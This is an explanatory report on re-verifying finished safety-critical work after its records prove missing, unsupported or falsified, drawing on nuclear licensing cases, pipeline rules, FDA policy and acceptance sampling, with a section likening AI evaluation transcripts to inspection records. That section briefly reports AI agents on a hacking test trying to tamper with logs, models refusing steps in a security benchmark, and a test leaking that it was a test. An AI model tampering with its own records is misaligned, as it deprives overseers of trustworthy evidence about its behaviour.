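# Re-verifying completed safety-critical work after its records are found unreliable

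## What inspection and test records prove, and how they fail

Re-verification is any new effort to establish that finished work is safe when its original records no longer suffice. It is needed because much safety-critical work is hidden once it is finished. For example, a welder joins two steel plates in the lining of a nuclear plant's cooling-water system, an inspector examines the joint and signs a form, and a crew pours concrete over it. After that, the form is the only easy evidence that the weld is good. If the form later turns out to be missing, doubtful or false, someone must decide whether to break up the concrete, calculate what a bad weld would do, or accept the weld as it is. Regulators and builders have faced that decision over nuclear plants, a railway station, steel forgings and a radiological clean-up. In 2026, AI developers began to face a version of it over finished safety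 tests of their models.

*Byron Station Units 1 and 2* (1983), a letter from Commonwealth Edison to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes welds that were out of reach at the company's Byron nuclear station in Illinois. A contractor had built a liner for the plant's essential service water between 1977 and 1978, and by 1983 all of it lay in concrete and underground. The remaining evidence was about the inspections. An authorised nuclear inspector had checked how the pieces fitted together before welding and had watched some of the magnetic-particle tests, which reveal cracks at or near the surface of steel. The reinforcing bars in the plant's concrete were also out of reach. The original inspectors had checked only the size and spacing of the bars, and representatives of the structural contractor and of two of the owner's departments had signed before each pour.

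### The rules behind the signature

In the United States such signatures have a legal basis. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Part 50*, which dates from 1970, sets 18 quality assurance criteria for nuclear power plants and fuel reprocessing plants. It defines quality assurance as the planned and systematic actions that give "adequate confidence" that a structure, system or component will perform satisfactorily in service. The definition covers what people have reason to believe about the hardware as well as its physical condition, so a perfect weld that nobody checked does not meet it.

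The criteria cover a weld from start to finish. Someone must write a procedure that includes the standard for accepting the work. The welder must be qualified, and so must anyone who tests the weld by X-ray or another nondestructive method. Measuring instruments need periodic calibration. Someone other than the welder must inspect the work, and the people responsible for quality must be independent enough of cost and schedule to raise a problem. The owner may also set hold points, where work must stop until the owner's representative consents to continue. The last step is the inspector's sign-off. Its supporting record must identify the inspector, the type of observation, the result, whether the result was acceptable, and what was done about any deficiency. The owner must also keep closely related data, such as the qualifications of the people involved.

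Traceability links these records to the items they describe. A number identifies each item throughout fabrication, installation and use, and is marked either on the item or on records that can be traced to it. For steel this is often the heat number, which identifies the batch of molten metal the piece came from. Without traceability, an owner may have a faultless certificate but not know which of several hundred plates it describes.

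When inspecting a product is impossible or disadvantageous, Appendix B also allows the builder to monitor the methods, equipment and people that produce it instead. The record then describes how the product was made, not the finished product.

A signed weld inspection form combines several claims: that it concerns this weld and no other, that the inspection took place, that the inspector was competent, that the method could have revealed the flaws that matter, that the result met the standard, and that nobody has changed the entry since. Any one of these can be false while the others are true, and the form alone seldom shows which. American regulators nonetheless rely heavily on such forms. In an article about the Comanche Peak plant and its 11 million pages of construction paperwork, The Texas Observer (1987) wrote that a plant without proper documentation might as well not exist, since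 nobody can certify it as safe.

These rules may soon have a lighter alternative. In July 2026 the NRC proposed an optional Appendix T, which its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reviewed in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). Appendix T would be open only to repeat builds of an established design with no change to the safety equipment, and applicants would need procedures for using it. It may also remove the need for the NRC to oversee suppliers, in which case plant owners would rely more on their own checks of suppliers' paperwork. The committee judged the proposal an adequate substitute for Appendix B in repeat builds. Appendix B would stay in place for everyone else. The NRC was aiming to take up a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor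 Licensing Overhaul* (2026).

### Learning about the work without its record

When a record fails, the most direct remedy is to reinspect the finished work by looking at it or measuring it again. Some work can't be reinspected, and Commonwealth Edison had to define which work at Byron was inaccessible. The company counted work as inaccessible if someone would have to dismantle something to reach it, but not if crews only had to strip off fireproofing or insulation. It also counted work as inaccessible if the original inspection had concerned an event that nobody could recreate, such as the placing of concrete or the temperature of a weld between one pass of the welder and the next. Inspectors may therefore be able to see a finished weld but unable to recheck its temperature during welding.

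In reanalysis, engineers show by calculation that the work is safe even if the doubtful items are as bad as they could credibly be. The National Bureau of Standards' *Consideration of fracture mechanics analysis and defect dimension measurement assessment* documents an early example from the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline. The US Department of Transportation expected requests for waivers on defective girth welds, which join one length of pipe to the next, and asked the bureau for help. The bureau measured the mechanical properties of the weld metal, then used fracture mechanics, the theory of how cracks start and grow, to calculate how large a defect a weld could safely contain. It also assessed how well engineers could size the existing defects from field X-ray films. According to a later bureau report, this kind of calculation avoided unnecessary repairs to many welds while maintaining assurance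 that the pipeline was sound.

That calculation still relied on records, namely the films. American Experience, a US documentary series, recounts that a subcontractor on the same pipeline falsified weld X-rays. An engineer cannot get a defect size for the equations from a false film. The engineer must then either assume the worst credible defect, in which case the weld may fail the calculation, or get a new measurement.

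Both methods need a boundary, because when one form has a problem, others may have it too. The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), a procedure for inspecting plants with performance problems, distinguishes extent of condition from extent of cause. A review of extent of condition looks for the same fault elsewhere, such as another failed valve or inadequate procedure, while a review of extent of cause looks for other problems the underlying cause may have produced. In the procedure's example, a plant had found a misalignment in its safety injection system, which supplies emergency cooling water. The fire protection staff realised that their equipment was tagged and aligned by the same method, and so might have the same weakness.

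If an inspector has forged a signature, the extent of condition includes the other forms with forged signatures. The extent of cause includes the schedule pressure or lax supervision that made forgery attractive and that may have influenced people in other departments.

### Five failures

The simplest failure is a missing record. In early 2022 the company building two new reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia announced that inspection records were incomplete or missing for much of the material and equipment in the first, as World Nuclear News' *Further delay in startup of Vogtle AP1000s* reported. The reactor was close to loading fuel. E&E News' *Plant Vogtle hits new delays; costs surge near $30B* reported "tens of thousands" of missing or incomplete records and a delay of three to six months that would cost $920 million. One state-appointed monitor estimated the cost at around $500 million,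 according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The NRC completed its review of the reactor's required inspections and tests in August 2022, before fuel loading.

A missing inspection form may be only a filing problem, where someone inspected the item and the form was lost. It can also mean that nobody inspected the item, and it went into service without the check its acceptance depended on. The number of missing forms does not show which happened, and the same set of missing forms may include both cases.

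A record can also be complete and honest but unsupported, so that nobody can rely on it even if it is true. This happened at Byron, where in 1982 the NRC found fault with how contractors had assessed and certified their quality-control inspectors. Commonwealth Edison disputed part of this, saying that the industry's reading of the standard had changed over the years, that the standard permitted alternative criteria, and that an independent testing contractor had been checking the inspectors' work all along. But for some inspectors, including some who had left the site, the company could not show that they had been qualified when they signed.

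Such a record does not show how far the inspector's judgement can be trusted, which varies with the task. The company itself distinguished features such as the size and shape of a part, where two people will usually get the same answer, from features such as the look of a weld, which depend on the inspector's eye. An untrained person with a tape measure may well record a correct length, but their view that a weld looked acceptable carries much less weight.

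Falsification is worse because people can no longer presume that the same person's other entries were made in good faith. A falsified record is one that someone knowingly made or altered to say what did not happen. It leaves open whether the inspection took place, what it found, and why anyone lied. The motive matters because an inspector who invents results to avoid work may be signing for good welds, while one who invents them to hide a crack is signing for a bad one. The record can look identical in both cases. A missing record leaves a gap that people can notice, but a competent forgery passes for evidence until something outside the file contradicts it.

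Alteration after the event is a narrower problem, because the inspection took place and its true result was once on file. An untouched copy, a backup or the inspector's own notebook may show that result without anyone re-inspecting the work. Until such a copy turns up, nobody knows what the original entry was or how many other entries were changed with it. Some alterations are legitimate, as when an inspector strikes out a wrong reading, writes in the right one and initials the correction, leaving both versions visible. In AI testing, an AI may make the change. Greenblatt (2026) reports that AI agents on a hacking test tried to tamper with logs.

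In the last kind of failure, the record accurately describes a test that did not measure what people later claimed it did. This involves no misconduct and no missing records. It could easily happen with the reinforcing bars at Byron. A truthful record of the bars' size and spacing is good evidence of both, but anyone who cited it as evidence of the steel's strength would be wrong, even though every entry was correct. Appendix B guards against one form of the problem by requiring test procedures to ensure that prerequisites are met, instruments are adequate and conditions are suitable. Checking signatures will not expose this failure, because the signatures are genuine, so a reviewer has to compare what the test measured with what people claim it showed.

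None of these failures shows that the work is bad. By the company's account, the NRC did not find that the deficiencies at Byron had compromised the quality of construction. It still issued a violation and required the company to verify the completed work in some way. Conversely, if a reinspector opens up a doubtful weld and finds it sound, the plant gains a new record for that weld, but anyone who had to rely on the old one was lucky that the work was good. The old record is no more reliable than before, and neither are the others that the same inspector signed.

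### The records of an AI evaluation

Before people rely on an AI model, which is a trained program, an AI safety evaluation tests what it can do or tends to do. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines most of the other parts of an evaluation. A task is a single test with set inputs and criteria for success, and each attempt at it is a trial. The model works inside a test environment, which consists of the software and machines used for the test, including the model's tools and the limits on its network access. The evaluation transcript is the stored log of a trial, containing the model's instructions, reasoning and actions, and the responses it received. A scorer, which Anthropic calls a grader, decides whether the trial succeeded. The scorer may be a program, another model or a person. The developer then publishes the combined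 scores in a report and uses them to help decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

In a model evaluation, the transcript corresponds to the inspection record, the scorer to the inspector, the score to the sign-off, and the release decision to accepting the weld and pouring the concrete. Once the evaluators shut the environment down, the transcript may be all that remains of the trial. Like the temperature of a weld between passes, the trial can't be observed again later. Because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, repeating the task produces a new trial rather than recreating the original.

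The parallel is inexact in one important way, because Appendix B separates the welder from the inspector, while the model under test writes much of its own transcript. Anthropic therefore distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking model may end its transcript with a statement that the flight is booked when the database contains no reservation. A scorer that checks only that statement can pass a failed trial.

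Accurate records of the wrong thing are a familiar problem in this field. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a test on Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security challenges in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. They ran each challenge ten times and got unexpectedly low scores. When they read a sample of the transcripts, they found the model declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. The scorer had correctly recorded that the model did not find the text, but the score understated how well the model could hack because some of the failures were refusals. A developer who relied on this score would have underrated a dangerous ability. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" caught only some of the refusals, because the models phrased them in many ways.

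Faults in the task can mislead in the same way. Anthropic cites tasks that ask a model to write a script without saying where to save it, while the scorer looks in only one place. A capable model then fails because the instructions were incomplete. Dubois and colleagues mention another fault in AgentHarm, which tests whether models will carry out harmful requests. Its error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. Researchers noticed this only later. The transcripts were accurate, but they recorded how a model behaves when it has a clue that it is being tested, which may differ from how it behaves in use.

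Nuclear builders have had binding rules on inspection and test records for more than half a century. In AI, consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST. NIST was seeking comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft set of voluntary practices for evaluators.

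## When doubt about the records is enough to reopen finished work

Rules about keeping records do not settle what to do when a record fails. An owner facing an order to dig up a buried weld may reply that a bad form does not make a bad weld, and that is true. The case for reopening the matter concerns what people are entitled to rely on. It has four steps:

1. People accepted the work because of its record.
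2. The record no longer supports that acceptance.
3. Nothing else supports it.
4. So the acceptance lapses until new evidence replaces the record.

Accepting this argument means agreeing only that the old reason for trusting the weld has gone. The weld may still be sound, and a calculation, a load test or a lower operating pressure might provide a new reason to trust it without anyone breaking the concrete. American nuclear law works similarly. According to the law article *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, compliance with the regulations creates a presumption of "reasonable assurance" of safety, which holds until someone shows circumstances that cast doubt on it.

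The first step is seldom wholly true, because owners usually have several reasons for accepting a piece of work. At Byron, for instance, an authorised inspector had watched some of the crack tests on the buried liner. If two checks are independent, losing one weakens the case for the work, but the other still supports it. Often, though, the checks are not independent. A supervisor's countersignature adds no evidence if the supervisor didn't look at the weld.

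The second step is a matter of degree, because an unqualified inspector's measurements can be trusted more than the same person's opinion of a weld. Acceptance may therefore lapse for some entries on a page but not others.

The disagreement is mostly about the third and fourth steps. Owners object that most work with unreliable records is probably sound, that years of trouble-free service are also evidence, and that opening up finished work can damage it.

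### How much safety an inspection provides

A small calculation helps with the first of these objections. Suppose a contractor makes 1,000 steel brackets and 50 of them (5%) are defective. An inspector examines them all, catches 90% of the defective ones and never rejects a good one. The inspector rejects 45 brackets and passes 955. Five of those 955 are defective, so a passed bracket has about a 0.5% chance of being defective.

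Now suppose we learn that the inspector never left the office. Crews installed all 1,000 brackets, and 50 of them are defective, so any one bracket has a 5% chance of being bad. The owner had been counting on a defect rate one-tenth of that, even though the brackets were in the same condition before the discovery.

The importance of the defect rate depends on how many brackets have to hold at once. If a pipe needs all 20 of its brackets to be good, and defects are independent, the chance that they all are is about 90% at the lower defect rate and about 36% at the higher one, even though 95% of individual brackets are sound at the higher rate.

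An owner rarely knows that no inspection took place. If four in five of the doubtful forms describe real inspections, the chance that a given bracket is bad is 0.8 × 0.5% plus 0.2 × 5%, or about 1.4%. If an inspector instead examined all 1,000 brackets, found 45 bad ones, and passed them anyway to keep the job on schedule, the defect rate across the batch is still 5%, as it would be with no inspection, but among the 45 brackets with false forms it is 100%. Investigators who can tell which forms are false can go straight to those 45 brackets, but otherwise they have to search the whole batch.

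### Whether later service can replace the record

Later testing can make up for some of the missing inspection. Suppose the owner load-tests all 1,000 of the same brackets in a way that breaks half of the defective ones, and crews replace the 25 that break with good ones. That leaves 25 bad brackets, or 2.5%, so the risk is still about five times what the owner originally believed.

Ordinary service may do much less to resolve doubt about the work. If brackets are meant to hold a pipe during an earthquake, ten years without an earthquake are almost no evidence that they will. Service is good evidence only about loads the work has already borne, and only if the work has not deteriorated since.

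A gas pipeline explosion in San Bruno, California, showed that decades of service do not prove a pipe is safe. Pacific Gas and Electric had installed the line in 1956, and its records listed the pipe there as seamless. In September 2010, after carrying gas for 54 years, the pipe burst and the explosion killed eight people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the pipe had a defective welded seam and had burst at a pressure below the permitted maximum.

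So the third step of the argument can fail, but the length of time the work has been in service is not enough to show that it does. The owner has to show that the work has withstood conditions at least as severe as those it will face, preferably with a margin, and that a slowly growing crack would not have used up that margin since then.

### When checking is worth the cost

Even if acceptance has lapsed, it doesn't follow that someone should open up the work. Breaking concrete around a steel plate can damage the reinforcing bars beside it. Inspectors in an operating nuclear plant may receive a radiation dose, and a crew digging down to a gas main may hit it. A simple rule sets the benefit of looking against the cost. Re-verify if

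p × d × L > C,

where p is the probability of a serious defect, d is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and C is the cost of the check.

If a serious defect has a 2% probability and would cause a $500 million loss, a check with an 80% chance of finding it is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 million = $8 million. The owner should do the check if it costs $5 million. At that price the break-even probability is 1.25%, so an owner who thinks a serious defect is less likely than that should spend the money elsewhere.

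The $500 million is the average loss from leaving a serious defect in place, including cases where the defect never does any harm. If one such defect in ten would lead to a $5 billion accident and the rest would do nothing, the average is $500 million. Putting the full $5 billion into the formula would make the check look ten times as valuable as it is.

The cost of checking has to include the harm it might do. Suppose there is a 1% chance that opening up the work causes $400 million of damage. That raises the expected cost by $4 million, to $9 million, so the owner should leave the work closed and look for a gentler method.

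A more basic weakness of the rule is that nobody may know p, because the inspection record was the main evidence about it. After a discovery of falsified forms, honest engineers might put the probability of a serious defect anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. The check is then worth between $2 million and $20 million, so the formula doesn't show whether to spend $5 million on it. A small, cheap check may still narrow the range enough to decide.

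Adding up the losses from each defect separately also goes wrong when defects share a cause. If one unqualified inspector approved every support on a plant's emergency cooling pipes, an earthquake could bring down several supports together. The plant might survive losing any one pipe but not all of them, so the total would be too low.

The owner pays the $5 million for the check, but much of the $500 million loss would fall on the neighbours. If the owner's share of the loss is only $200 million, the check is worth $3.2 million to the owner, who therefore has good reason to decline it. This is one good reason for regulators to set the threshold themselves. Another is to deter false certification. If a company could leave falsely certified work alone whenever it was probably sound, false certificates would carry little penalty, and inspectors under pressure to sign them would have less reason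 to refuse.

### The Callaway test

Regulators have differed on how much doubt justifies reopening finished work. One of the best-known American tests came in the licensing of the Callaway nuclear plant in Missouri. Builders had embedded several hundred structural steel plates in concrete before June 1977, when defects came to light in the plates' welds and a stop-work order followed. From then on, the programme was 100% reinspection, according to *Applicant's Response to Joint Intervenors' Petition for Reconsideration* (1983), filed by the plant's owner, Union Electric. Local groups opposing the operating licence argued that the company had never proved the older plates safe, though they later dropped that objection to machine-welded plates.

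In September 1983, an NRC appeal board ruled for the company in decision ALAB-740. NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1983), which another appeal board issued that December in a case about the Diablo Canyon plant in California, restates the test. New evidence about construction quality is significant if it shows either uncorrected errors that endanger safe operation or a breakdown in quality assurance large enough to "raise legitimate doubt" that the plant can operate safely.

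The second possibility is close to the four-step argument because nobody has to find a bad weld, but the doubt has to concern the plant as a whole. The Diablo Canyon board explained that it chose this standard because thousands of workers had spent millions of hours on the plant, errors were inevitable, and no inspection programme could catch them all. A licence therefore required reasonable assurance of safe operation rather than perfection.

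The Callaway opponents soon tried again, using an NRC inspection report on the plant's design that listed 29 negative findings, 12 unresolved items and 9 observations. The board turned them down in November 1983, in an order that the NRC's legal director circulated with a covering note (Cunningham, *Appeal Board Decision in Callaway*, 1983). The board gave little weight to the number of findings. The report mainly concerned design, while the dispute was about construction, and the inspectors had found no pervasive breakdown. The board then checked whether each finding the opponents relied on led to a safety problem.

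One of those findings concerned a pipe anchor. It was designed to straddle the two halves of a split steel plate, but the builders had attached it to only one. Union Electric's engineers recalculated the loads and found that one half was strong enough. They then checked the extent of condition and found it small. The plant had only six pipe supports of the same design, and the engineers reviewed them and changed none.

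Another finding, about earthquake loads, was harder to dismiss. Engineers had recalculated how the floors of one building would shake in an earthquake, using the building as it now stood, and some of the results were well above the original design figures. They had not yet sent the new figures to the engineers responsible for the equipment on those floors. The board did not reopen the hearing over this, but it ordered the company and the NRC's staff to report whether the new loads exceeded what the design allowed. It ruled only after considering the point, and concluded that all the matters the groups had raised were readily explained and posed no safety threat. A regulator that is unsure whether doubt about the records is serious enough to reopen finished work can likewise ask the owner one specific question before deciding.

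The Diablo Canyon case shows how demanding the test is. The parties had already agreed to reopen the question of design quality, and opponents argued from extent of cause that construction must be suspect too, because the same managers and quality manual governed both. The board called this inference "gross speculation" because the two programmes had different staff and different methods of checking work and correcting mistakes. It wanted evidence of actual problems in construction.

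The opponents pointed out that a contractor had hired many new welders and inspectors within about three months, that inspectors were working 60 to 70 hours a week or more, and that they had missed some faulty welds. The board replied that such lapses were minor and normal with new staff, and that the plant's owner had noticed the problem almost at once and carried out ten audits. It took the episode as a sign that quality assurance was working.

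That reading is reasonable on those facts, but it makes the opponents' case hard to prove. Errors the owner has caught count as evidence that the system works, and opponents can't cite errors that nobody has caught. They would need to find serious errors that the system missed, which outsiders can seldom do without access to the plant. The board did at least hold a four-day hearing on whether to reopen, with cross-examination, and let the opponents add new evidence.

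All of these rulings decided whether to reopen a licensing hearing, not whether an engineer should look again at a particular weld. An owner who wins on the Callaway test still has to correct known deficiencies under Appendix B, and the NRC can still issue violations, as it did at Byron.

### The pipeline records rule

Gas pipeline regulators took a different approach after San Bruno, making inadequate records enough to require re-verification. The federal Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) issued the rule *Pipeline Safety* in 2019 in response to Congress and the National Transportation Safety Board. Its central requirement, now in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) as *Maximum allowable operating pressure reconfirmation*, is that operators must re-establish a line's permitted pressure if the records supporting it are not "traceable, verifiable, and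 complete".

Under the agency's 2012 guidance, a traceable record links clearly to original information about a stretch of pipe. A verifiable record is confirmed by separate documents, and a complete record has a signature, date or other mark showing that somebody finished it.

The requirement applies even if nobody has found a flaw in the pipe or shown that the operator's quality system has broken down, but it covers only onshore steel transmission lines in more heavily populated places or in other areas where a rupture would do the most harm. This is a crude version of the decision rule above. The agency can't estimate the probability of a defect for every undocumented pipe, so it uses location to select the pipes where the loss would be large.

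The rule also covers some old lines whose permitted pressure is based only on past operation. Earlier regulations had let operators keep running these lines at the highest pressure they had reached in the five years before July 1970, with no margin above it. The San Bruno line was one of them. If such a line runs at a fairly high stress for its steel and lies in an area the rule covers, it can now need reconfirmation even when the operator has a perfect record of those five years.

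An operator can choose among six methods of confirming a pipeline's permitted pressure, including a pressure test. To keep a line running at 500 pounds per square inch, for example, the operator can test it to at least 625, because the permitted pressure is the test pressure divided by 1.25. If records of the pipe's diameter, wall thickness, seam or steel grade are missing, the operator must also obtain that information. Part of it comes from metal that crews already cut out to attach the test equipment, so they need to cut fewer extra holes.

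The operator can instead skip the test and lower the pressure. The limit is then the highest pressure the line actually sustained in the five years before October 2019, divided by 1.25, which gives 400. The line must have held that higher pressure for a total of at least eight hours within a 30-day period, so a brief spike does not count. Both methods leave the same margin, because the pipe has already held 1.25 times the limit, either in the test or in service.

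The required pressure reduction is larger where more people are at risk. If a line once ran through open country, the area has since filled with buildings, and the key records are missing, the operator may have to halve the pressure from 500 to 250. For small lines whose rupture would affect a radius of no more than 150 feet, the operator divides the pressure by only 1.1, which gives about 455, but must add regular patrols and leak surveys.

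The remaining options are to replace the pipe, use another technology after notifying the agency, or carry out an engineering critical assessment. The eCFR defines this assessment as reanalysis by fracture mechanics, which is much like the calculation for the Trans-Alaska pipeline.

A standard for records also has to define what counts as an adequate old record. In 2022 PHMSA wrote in a letter that even pressure tests from before August 1970, when the federal rules began, needed every item on the modern list of test records. It later withdrew the letter, and its *Pipeline Safety* (2025) reversed the position, mainly because Congress had barred the agency from applying new testing standards to existing pipelines. The agency added that the stricter reading would have invalidated every older test with incomplete paperwork, at significant cost to the industry.

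That may well be the right reading of the law, but it does not make the old records more informative. If a test sheet from 1965 omits how long the pipe held the pressure, engineers today don't know, whether or not anyone was required to record it. The agency has promised guidance on what records of such tests must contain.

### The drug regulator's policy

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a third threshold, based on the conduct of the people who supplied the data. In the late 1980s, investigators found that generic drug makers had bribed FDA staff and submitted false test results. The agency responded in 1991 with *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities*, now usually called the application integrity policy.

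The FDA's policy applies when a company has committed a wrongful act that raises significant questions about the reliability of its data. Wrongful acts include fraud and bribery, but also a pattern of errors that makes data unreliable, even if the errors came from incompetence or negligence. The FDA then ordinarily stops its scientific review of the affected applications and assesses whether the data are valid. It expects the company to cooperate, remove the people responsible from any authority over the data, commission a credible outside review and commit to a written correction plan.

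Doubt extends to more work under this threshold than under the other two. Once a company has fabricated results for one drug, the FDA may set aside its applications for other drugs before finding anything wrong with them. It does this because reviewers have to trust the company for almost everything in an application. They can't re-examine a tablet that a laboratory dissolved three years ago, whereas engineers at Callaway could at least recalculate the load on a plate.

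### Who has to prove what

In nuclear licensing, whether doubt about the records is enough depends on the stage of the proceeding. Before a licence is granted, the company has the ultimate burden of proof, as Young (1983) set out for Byron in *NRC Staff Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*. A licensing board refused the company a licence in January 1984 because it had not met that burden, as the *Proposed Supplemental Initial Decision* recounts. Once the hearing has closed, the burden moves to whoever wants it reopened, and the Diablo Canyon board called that burden a heavy one. The request must be timely, raise a significant safety issue, and present new evidence that bears on the outcome.

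It is not entirely clear how strongly the evidence must point to a different result. The Callaway board wrote that a different result "might" have followed, while the Diablo Canyon board wrote three weeks later that it "would" have. Union Electric's filing used both words in the same paragraph. The difference matters a great deal to someone who has evidence of forged forms but no access to the welds, because they can often show that the result might have changed but rarely that it would have.

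Putting the burden on outsiders is fairer if the company must disclose what it knows. At Callaway, neither the company nor the NRC's staff had told the board about the critical design report. The board agreed with them that the report would not have changed the result, but called the decision not to disclose it "a close one". It said a party in doubt should disclose, because it is the board's job to judge what matters.

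Pipeline operators always bear the burden of proof, because they must make and keep the records that justify their permitted pressure. A gap in those records counts against them, whatever its cause. Under the FDA's policy, the burden falls on the company only after the agency has found a wrongful act.

The three approaches can treat the same facts very differently. Suppose an inspector signed 200 weld forms, nobody can now show that the inspector was trained, and nobody has found a bad weld. An opponent would have little chance of using the forms to reopen a closed nuclear hearing, because 200 welds among many thousands would cast little doubt on the plant. Under a rule like the one for pipelines, the missing training records alone would be enough to reopen the work, if the rule required those records. Under the FDA's approach, the decision would depend on whether the forms were part of a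 wider pattern.

If the inspector made up the results, the pipeline operator's duties would stay the same. The FDA, however, would begin to doubt the company's other submissions, and the nuclear board would want to know how many other forms the inspector had made up and whether supervisors had allowed it.

The pipeline approach is the easiest to apply, and it doesn't depend on an outsider finding the problem. But operators will spend a lot of money checking pipe that is sound. The Callaway test avoids much of that expense, but it works well only if someone with access to the plant is looking for problems and is free to report them.

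### What may continue in the meantime

Re-verification can take years, and somebody has to decide how the doubtful work may be used in the meantime. The earlier figures give a rough guide. A 2% chance of a defect that would cause an average loss of $500 million is an expected loss of $10 million, or $500,000 a year if spread evenly over a 20-year life. If closing the plant costs $50 million a year, the owner should keep it open while the checks go on. If running it at lower power costs $200,000 a year and halves the risk, the owner should do that, because it cuts the expected loss by $250,000 a year. The answer can easily change if the risk is concentrated in the near future, or if nobody can estimate it.

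The pipeline rule follows roughly this logic. Operators have until July 2028 to deal with half of the affected mileage and until July 2035, or in some cases later, to deal with all of it. They don't have to lower the pressure in the meantime unless they choose that as their method. An operator who wants up to a year more must tell the agency what temporary safety measures the delay calls for. These deadlines allow undocumented pipe to run near houses for a long time, which is easier to defend for a line with a large margin than for one running close to its limit. The rule gives both the same final deadline.

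The FDA treats new products differently from existing ones. In 2009 it applied the policy to applications that relied on data from one of the drug maker Ranbaxy's factories in India. It stopped reviewing them, but said it had found no health risk in the company's drugs already on sale and advised patients to keep taking them. A ban would also have carried a risk, because suddenly stopping a medicine can harm patients.

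Nuclear regulators have sometimes gone further and shut down a working plant. In March 1987 the NRC closed the two operating reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *You Might be Operating an Unsafe Reactor If…* quotes the order, in which the official who signed it wrote that he was "unable to determine" that the plant would operate safely. This lack of assurance was enough to close the plant, without proof that an accident was likely. Neither a sound design nor good construction records could resolve the doubt, because it concerned the people running the reactors.

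Restrictions disrupt the least during construction, when a pause delays the project but doesn't cut off anyone's electricity or gas. The stop-work order at Callaway kept builders from embedding more plates in concrete before anyone had looked at the welds, though it could do nothing about the plates already embedded.

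## How much to re-check: sampling and the Byron nuclear plant

Once an owner has to re-verify finished work, someone must decide how much to check. Checking everything gives the firmest answer but can be slow and expensive, so engineers often check part of the work and draw a conclusion about the rest. Acceptance sampling is the branch of statistics that covers such decisions. Inspectors use it to decide how many items to take from a batch and how many bad ones to tolerate before rejecting the batch.

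Drawing a conclusion can be hard even with a very large sample. At Byron, the owner's contractors re-checked more than 200,000 items, but opponents of the plant could still argue that the contractors had sampled the wrong thing.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a fraction p of a large batch of welds is defective. If an inspector picks one weld at random, the chance that it is sound is 1 − p. The chance that two random welds are both sound is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that n of them are all sound is (1 − p)^n.

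If 5% of the welds are defective, ten random welds will all pass about 60% of the time, so ten clean welds are weak evidence. The chance that 59 will all pass is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. If an inspector checks 59 random welds and all are clean, then either fewer than 5% of the batch are defective or an event with less than a one-in-twenty chance has occurred. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the defect rate is below 5%. Reaching the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean welds, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. In general, the number of clean items needed is roughly 3/p, where p is the defect-rate limit written as a decimal.

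Batch size hardly matters if the batch is much larger than the sample. A sample of 59 welds with no defects provides about as much assurance for a batch of a million as for one of two thousand. Small batches need somewhat smaller samples, such as 45 welds for a batch of 100. A fixed percentage is therefore a poor guide, since 20% of 50 welds is only 10, which is too few, while 20% of 10,000 is 2,000, which is more than necessary. Owners and regulators still use fixed fractions, such as one-fifth of inspectors at Byron and a one-third resample at the Hunters Point clean-up in San Francisco.

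A batch that passes a test with 95% confidence can still have much less than a 95% chance of being good. Suppose a careless contractor delivers 1,000 batches. In 900 of them, 5% of the welds are defective, and the other 100 are perfect. About 44 of the bad batches will pass the 59-weld test by luck, along with all the perfect ones, so roughly 30% of the batches that pass are bad.

### Where the formula goes wrong

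The formula assumes that inspectors choose welds at random. If they check only the welds they can reach from the floor, and welders did their worst work in the cramped spaces near the ceiling, the sample will make the batch look better than it is.

Random sampling also works best when everything in the batch was made and inspected in much the same way. Suppose ten inspectors each approved 100 welds, and one of them missed 30 bad ones while the others missed none. Only 3% of the batch is defective, so a random sample of 59 will contain no bad welds about one time in six. That result would support the correct conclusion that fewer than 5% of all the welds are bad, but it would not reveal that 30% of one inspector's welds are bad.

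Finally, the re-check has to detect the defects that are present. If a second inspector notices only half of them, a batch that is 5% defective looks 2.5% defective. The chance that 59 sampled welds all appear clean is then about 22%, and 119 must all appear clean to give the original level of confidence.

Work with a low defect rate can still contain one critical defect. If one weld among 1,000 has a defect that could cause an accident, a random sample of 59 will miss it 94% of the time, and a sample of 299 will miss it 70% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the inspector would have to check 950 welds. Where one failure would be disastrous, the owner should identify the items that matter most and check all of them instead of a sample.

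### What to do after a failure

If one of the 59 welds turns out to be bad, the owner may want to keep sampling, and can do so legitimately. A plan that allows one defect needs 93 welds for the same confidence. But if an inspector plans on 59, finds one defect and then adds 34 more, the batch gets a second chance to pass. A batch that is 5% defective passes about 7.5% of the time under this procedure. The inspector should therefore set the rule for enlarging the sample before seeing any results.

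Deciding where to look next takes more than arithmetic. If the bad weld came from a welder who had just started, it makes sense to check the rest of that welder's early work, then the early work of others with the same training. This is a search for the extent of condition. Another 34 welds drawn from the whole site might include none of these welders' early work.

### Why the board refused the licence

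The doubt at Byron was about the contractors' inspectors, not any known serious defect. In February 1983, Commonwealth Edison began a reinspection programme in which properly certified inspectors would repeat a sample of the doubtful inspections and compare the results.

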